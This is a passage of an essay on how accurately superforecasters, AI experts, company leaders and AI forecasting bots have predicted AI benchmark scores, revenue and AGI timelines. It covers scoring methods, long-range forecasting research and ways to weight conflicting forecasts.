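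The time-horizon question doesn't resolve until the end of December. If horizons kept doubling every four months after METR's May result, they would reach about 12 hours by then. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, they would reach nearly 7 hours, twice what the panel expected. Todd forecast 6 hours. Superforecasters gave very slightly higher forecasts than experts on this question, so they have not always predicted the slowest progress.

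AI companies' revenue surprised even people who expected fast progress. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company has annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual revenue at around $65 billion.

Superforecasters also had to predict when AI would overtake them. In LEAP's fifth survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score by 2028 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) test of how well AI predicts events. In July 2026, FRI announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched superforecasters' score. If so, the forecast was probably too late, though it was about beating that score, not matching it.

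Good Judgment disputes this. It has argued that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-term and rich in data, which favours AI, and that harder questions that depend on judgement had not yet been resolved. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the leading systems may be copying betting markets. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. If the best systems do the same, their scores on questions with market prices mostly reflect the accuracy of the markets.

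### Todd's ranking of the groups

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that experts had underestimated it by less, and that those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months usually takes six to 18 months.

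Todd's most striking example is mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published what appears to be a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, though checking it could take years. LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

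He blames two mistakes for his own low forecasts. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also added percentage points where he should have multiplied. Suppose an AI's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months takes it to 10% after two years, while doubling every six months takes it to 32%. Scores on new benchmarks tend to follow the second pattern.

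The ranking rests on little evidence. Todd scored five of his own formal forecasts, and three fell within his range of uncertainty while two were much too low. The questions overlap heavily, since an AI that reasons better will score higher in mathematics and programming and will sell better too. Todd also chose which results to discuss, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Questions about robots or self-driving cars might have produced a different ranking. Most of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or later, so the panel has hardly been tested.

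Todd's verdict on company leaders is the least secure part of his assessment, because few of them give probabilities and it is hard to measure how far off they were. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, marks this as false and adds that the number of lines isn't a meaningful measure. Todd's rule would give Amodei until September 2026, but if the prediction came true then, after 18 months, it would still be wrong by a factor of at least three. The same collection marks as correct the sceptic Gary Marcus's prediction that no single AI would manage more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

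### Forecasters who did better

People who followed AI closely forecast 2025 quite well. The website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. These were the median forecasts, as reported by Epoch AI:

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
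|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

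OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, which made that forecast easier for anyone who had seen the results. Even so, the group's forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the forecasts most LEAP panelists made months later for the end of 2026.

This group overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and the growth of public concern, but it underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure. Even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, growth of three times a year, the top of the range many forecasters had in mind, would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

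Epoch also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological tasks. The AI Digest group made a similar but smaller mistake, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological, chemical and nuclear misuse to "high" in 2025. OpenAI did so that year.

### Growth and jobs

Most forecasters expected AI to have had little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that this is what happened. That counts in favour of the cautious forecasters, including the superforecasters.

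It is a modest success, because forecasting no change in a large economy over a year or two is usually safe, and FRI's no-change algorithm would have made the same forecast. It is also compatible with the revenue surprise, because $100 billion a year is enormous for companies this young but only about a thousandth of the world economy. Revenue could double twice more without showing up clearly in growth statistics. The harder forecasts, such as the LEAP experts' expectation that the number of US white-collar jobs will grow by 2% by 2030, have yet to resolve.

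### Why a missed benchmark need not mean a missed date

An AGI forecast depends on how fast AI's test scores will rise and how far AI will still be from AGI once its scores are high. A forecaster who mispredicts the scores can therefore still predict the date of AGI correctly.

When AI reaches a benchmark earlier than forecast, that result alone doesn't determine how far a forecaster should move her AGI date. In spring 2026, the LEAP superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028 and gave a conditional median of 2047 for AGI. Suppose AI manages those tasks in mid-2027, about one year after the survey instead of two. A forecaster who thinks the remaining 19 years of work are unaffected would move her AGI date to 2046. If she decides that all AI progress is running twice as fast as she thought, she would halve the whole 21-year wait and say about 2037. If she concludes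 that METR's tasks were easier than they looked, she might keep 2047.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task before 2030 predicted a year of test results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's dates.

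One cause is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, so an AI can beat human experts on RE-Bench without being able to do their jobs. Ramez Naam's data on work inside OpenAI and Google also suggest a gap between benchmark performance and real work.

The low forecasts are still a reason to doubt some of the late AGI dates. Several XPT teams expected AGI late because they doubted that AI would keep improving with more computing power. So far it has, so a superforecaster who gave 2060 for that reason should now give an earlier year. The benchmark results above need not change the mind of a superforecaster who gave 2060 because she thinks tests capture little of what professionals do. She would have more trouble explaining the revenue, since companies are paying for AI at a rate that almost nobody expected, presumably because they find it useful.

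## Does a good record on world events justify trusting forecasters about AGI?

A good record on world events is a reason to take a forecaster's view of AGI seriously, but a much weaker reason than for her view of next year's elections. Her record shows that she weighs evidence well and estimates her uncertainty accurately, which should help with almost any question. But most of the questions in that record resolved within about a year and resembled many earlier events. AGI may be decades away, and nothing like it has happened before. The few studies of longer forecasts suggest that skill declines as forecasters predict further ahead, and none of them covers a question much like AGI.

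### The case for trusting the record

Good forecasters are usually calibrated, meaning that the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Calibration alone takes little skill. Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.21. Another forecaster says 60% for 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% for the other 60, of which six happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores a better 0.15 because he can partly tell which events will happen.

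Superforecasters do well on both counts, and have years of practice at combining scattered evidence into a single probability and revising it. Most people who make predictions about AGI have never had their probabilities scored.

Pooling people's forecasts makes them more accurate. *Crowd forecasting infectious disease outbreaks*, by Servan-Schreiber and Larmanou, describes an experiment in predicting outbreaks of Ebola, measles and COVID-19, which the forecasting company Hypermind ran with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Most experts predicted poorly, and the crowd beat even the most accurate individual.

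Superforecasters also have less to gain from predicting early AGI dates than the head of an AI company does. They have some financial interest, since Good Judgment and FutureSearch sell forecasts, but their customers pay for accuracy on many subjects, not for optimism about AI.

No other group has a proven record of forecasting AI either. In 2022, the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts thought AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later they said 2025, although 80,000 Hours thinks AI could arguably do it by then. It attributes the researchers' errors to specialisation, since they can publish papers by focusing on one type of algorithm, which is little help in judging trends across the field.

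### What a million forecasts show

The largest study of forecasting accuracy so far appeared in the journal PNAS in October 2026. A team led by Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi, the play-money site Manifold, and Metaculus. According to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, the forecasts covered 12 subject areas over ten years and looked from a few hours to several years ahead. On a betting site, the price of a contract serves as the probability, so a contract that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens implies a 70% chance.

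On average, the forecasts were very well calibrated even a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when much of the information was still missing. Accuracy improved as the event approached, mostly because people got better at telling which events would happen. *The knowability of the future*, which appears to be an early version of the paper, concludes in its abstract that people may be able to assign reliable probabilities to future events earlier and more broadly than is often assumed.

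But the forecasts were biased in some of the areas that matter most. They were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Gilead told the Israeli newspaper Globes that security events given a 75% chance on the markets happened only about 63% of the time. People were better at predicting war than peace, and he suspects they let their hopes affect their judgement even with money at stake.

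*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, also suggests that money does not remove such errors. In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades were associated with more compressed prices (prices too close to 50%).

The PNAS result supports trusting forecasts in general, but it gives less support to forecasts about AGI. Gilead said that 80% of the questions concerned sport and economics, which leaves about 200,000 for all other areas. "Early" is also relative to the length of each contract, so an early forecast on a three-month contract, made a quarter of the way through, comes only about ten weeks before the answer is known.

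If crowds expect too much of technology, the Metaculus median of November 2030 for AGI is probably too early. Yet forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low, which suggests the opposite. Both findings could be right, because predicting whether a company will release a product by June is very different from predicting how high a test score will go. Readers can't use the study to decide which way to adjust an AGI date until someone separates its AI questions from the rest.

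Gilead gave two further reasons for caution, though he was not discussing AGI. He said errors cancel out only if people do not coordinate and are not too much alike, but many AGI forecasters have read the same posts and belong to the same groups. He also compared a calibrated market to a life insurer, which does not know whether a particular customer will die this year but knows roughly how many in a thousand will. The insurer can rely on that average because it has many similar customers, but AGI will arrive at most once, so being right on average is little help to someone planning for it.

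### How far ahead does the skill reach?

The Good Judgment Project's best evidence on how far ahead people can forecast comes from a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues. According to the Hindustan Times, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days in advance as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance.

There are two ways to extend this result to longer periods. Superforecasters may see five times as far as other people, or they may see 240 days further. The difference hardly matters for next year's events, but it matters a great deal for AGI:

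| Forecast made at the end of 2026 | If they see five times as far | If they see 240 days further |
|---|---|---|
| For the end of 2030 (1,461 days) | As good as others at 292 days | As good as others at 1,221 days |
| For the end of 2047 (21 years) | As good as others at about 4 years | As good as others at over 20 years |

If superforecasters can match other forecasters' accuracy from five times as far ahead, their forecasts for 2030 deserve a lot of respect. If their lead is always 240 days, they have almost no advantage on AGI. One comparison, 300 days against 60, can't show which pattern holds, and possibly neither does.

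Tetlock and three colleagues studied much longer periods in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). They examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time horizons on the topics where specialists had no advantage.

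This is encouraging, because it means at least some people can forecast some things decades ahead. Astral Codex Ten calls a study of 25-year forecasts, probably this one, the "lone bright spot" in research on the subject. But Tetlock's team chose variables that change slowly, so that forecasters would have a fair chance. Borders rarely move, for example, so a forecaster who expects little change will usually be right. AGI forecasts are about a technology that has been changing very fast. People who knew the subject also did better on nuclear weapons, which is an argument for listening to AI specialists as well as generalists.

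Older predictions can't fill the gap because they are often too vague to grade. For example, Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but the prediction included no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be.

### The case against

Without precedents for AGI, forecasters can't rely on base rates. Reasoning from a big idea usually produces worse forecasts than starting from base rates, but Astral Codex Ten suggests that for AI, reasoning from an idea such as the scaling laws may work better. If so, the habits that made superforecasters accurate on world events could make their AGI forecasts worse.

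Many superforecasters know little about AI, and they lack feedback on their AGI forecasts. A weather forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain too often finds out within weeks and corrects herself. A superforecaster whose forecasts have put AGI too far off since 2022 has learned this only from AI test results, which she may not think measure the right thing. Forecasters who update often tend to be more accurate on ordinary questions, but nobody can yet check whether an update to an AGI forecast improved it.

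Forecasting researchers disagree about how much the low AI forecasts should count against superforecasters. Some of those who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no problem. Events that a good forecaster calls 5% likely should happen one time in 20, and because AI abilities rise together, the misses between 2022 and 2026 may be a single piece of bad luck. Others thought something odd was going on. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published an apparent solution in September.

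Superforecasters' misses on AI can be strong evidence against their methods even if the misses were correlated and so count as a single miss. Suppose a reader starts by giving a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the methods are systematically too slow for AI. She thinks a miss this large had a 5% chance of happening if the methods work and a 30% chance if they don't. The miss is six times as likely if the methods don't work, so her odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. The result depends on her inputs. If she gave such a miss a 15% chance even with sound methods, her probability would rise only to 33%.

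### What Samotsvety's record covers

Samotsvety has one of the best published records of any group that has forecast AGI. Its founders won the 2021 season on INFER with a score of −3.259. That must be a total over many questions, not an average difference from other forecasters, because two Brier scores can't differ by more than 2, even on the doubled scale. A team could therefore improve its score by answering more questions as well as by answering them better.

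On Good Judgment Open's doubled Brier scale, Misha Yagudin's score is what a person would get by missing by 30 percentage points every time, and the median user's score is equivalent to missing by 37 points. He was clearly better than the typical user, but he was still often far from certain about events that were mostly less than a year away.

INFER covered topics closer to AI than most forecasting contests did. The site began as Foretell, a pilot project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) reported that the project aimed to anticipate changes in technology and security over the next five years and had built three scenarios about the AI industry and US-China tensions. A good record on INFER is therefore better evidence of skill at forecasting AI policy and chip exports than a good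 record on elections would be.

However, the INFER victory is evidence only about the three founders, not the eight others who took part in the September 2022 forecast. The team also says that most of its questions resolved within 12 months. The team's record therefore justifies confidence in its forecast of whether the US will tighten chip exports next year, but provides much less support for its 63% chance of AGI by 2050.

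### Lifland's ranking of whom to trust

When Lifland published the 2022 forecasts, he also ranked the sources whose views on AI risk he would give weight to:

1. People with great judgement who have spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, such as Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith.
2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts.
3. A combined forecast from superforecasters.
4. AI experts with great judgement who have not spent much time on AI risk.
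5. Everyone else, including the Metaculus community and surveys of AI researchers.

He was least sure about the fourth group, which he thought might belong as high as second. He objected to surveys because, in his view, most AI experts do not see it as their job to think about what very powerful AI will do, so their views are often incoherent. He admitted to bias in favour of his own team but, according to Samotsvety's post, was "pretty confident based on personal experience".

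The ranking rests on time spent and on judgement, and only judgement can be tested on other questions. Superforecasters have shown good judgement on those questions. It is less clear how to tell whether Cotra or Carlsmith has great judgement about AI risk, except by finding their arguments convincing, and people who already expect AGI soon will tend to see good judgement in those who agree with them.

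Lifland drew up his ranking for forecasts of risk, not dates, and its top two, Cotra and Samotsvety, hardly differ on dates. Cotra's median in 2022 was 2040, and Samotsvety's a few months later was 2041. The more important question for dates is whether to trust the two of them over the XPT superforecasters, who gave 2060. Later evidence favours Lifland's order to some extent, because superforecasters underestimated AI test results by more than AI specialists did. It doesn't show that Samotsvety deserves second place, since the team published no comparable set of forecasts on AI tests.

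### AI systems that forecast as well as people

In 2026, AI systems roughly caught up with strong human forecasters on ordinary questions. Metaculus has run regular contests between a team of ten Pro Forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. These are the bots' scores per question, where 0 is a tie and a negative number means that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bots' score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
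|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring result, so the bots could have been slightly ahead. In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

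In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best. Adding weaker forecasters to a strong group made it less accurate, which supports Lifland's preference for a selected team over an open crowd, at least when people can identify the best members beforehand.

AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. On 5 September, a bot won for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. But the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote that such results are closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

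Rankings in the Cup also depend on which entrants are included. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but as de Neufville notes, this means only that their scores are statistically indistinguishable. A few months earlier, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had reported scores of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI on questions taken from prediction markets. These scores appear to be 100 × (1 − √Brier), since that formula converts Good Judgment's Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 to almost exactly the same numbers.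 The gap is under five points on the 100-point scale, but the AI's error as measured by Brier score is 50% larger.

*The copier line* used 423,396 forecasts from 527 entries to test whether AI systems do more than copy the market prices they can see. It found that 442 entries did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

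### What this makes possible

People can now test forecasting skill cheaply on many kinds of question, which is the main change for AGI forecasting. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Researchers can therefore ask thousands of questions and see where accuracy drops.

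Researchers have started testing AI on conditional questions, such as how much more or less likely a stock market crash would be if one party won an election. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times, which nobody can do with world politics.

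Long-range forecasts could also become testable, because an AI, unlike a person, can work without knowledge of recent events. Developers already give their systems snapshots of old data and check the forecasts against what happened. In principle, someone could train an AI only on texts from before 1990, ask it about the next 25 years and score its answers the same day. But there is less old text to train on, later knowledge could leak in, and a good result might not apply to human superforecasters.

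Nobody can check long-range forecasts for years, and most forecasts of technology in 2040 partly depend on a forecast of AGI. For example, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. Its explanation set aside the possibility that transformative AI would speed up medicine, so the 7% partly depends on a forecast of AGI.

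Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have underestimated AI progress every year. This suggests that the error comes partly from the methods or evidence they share, although AI systems that learn from human writing and market prices may simply have copied it. Telling an AI to assume that AGI is near doesn't help. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that the AI then raises all its forecasts about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

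Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over AI in forecasts made years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly.

### Combining the forecasts

A reader who finds merit in both sides can give each group a weight, w for the superforecasters and 1 − w for the insiders, and average their probabilities:

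P = w × (superforecasters' probability) + (1 − w) × (insiders' probability)

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave AGI a 65% chance by 2028, which implies at least 65% by 2030. The LEAP superforecasters have not published a probability for 2030, but 5% is a reasonable guess, because the LEAP experts' answers imply about 20% by 2039 and the two groups' medians are close. Samotsvety's January 2023 estimate of 30% could be used instead.

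| Superforecasters' probability | Three quarters of the weight on superforecasters | Three quarters of the weight on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (guess based on LEAP) | 20% | 50% |
| 30% (Samotsvety, 2023) | 39% | 56% |

The first figure in the top row is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 65% = 20%. Changing the weight moves the answer by 30 percentage points in the top row and 17 or 18 in the bottom one. The size of this change is the change in weight multiplied by the gap between the two forecasts, so the weights matter most when the groups disagree most. Replacing one superforecaster group with another moves the answer by 19 points if superforecasters get most of the weight.

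The geometric mean of odds, with the same weights, gives 11% and 43% for the top row. The plain average suits this case better because the main uncertainty is which group to believe.

Such a calculation assumes that the forecasts describe the same event. Strictly speaking, these don't, because Samotsvety and LEAP defined AGI differently and Legg's definition is not known. If Legg meant a kind of AGI that is easier to achieve than LEAP's, his probability for LEAP's kind would be below 65%, and every figure in the table would also be lower.

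The weights should also depend on the question. Superforecasters deserve most of the weight on whether a government will restrict a new AI system next year, because that resembles the questions they have been scored on. Insiders deserve more weight on how good next year's AI will be, since they may have already seen it. Forecasting AGI by 2030 involves both kinds of question, so neither group clearly deserves three quarters of the weight.

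Every combination above puts the chance of AGI by 2030 above 10%, so someone who would start preparing at 10% doesn't need to decide how much weight to give superforecasters and insiders. That decision matters for someone who would act only if AGI by 2030 were more likely than not, because the combined probability rises above 50% as weight shifts from superforecasters to insiders.
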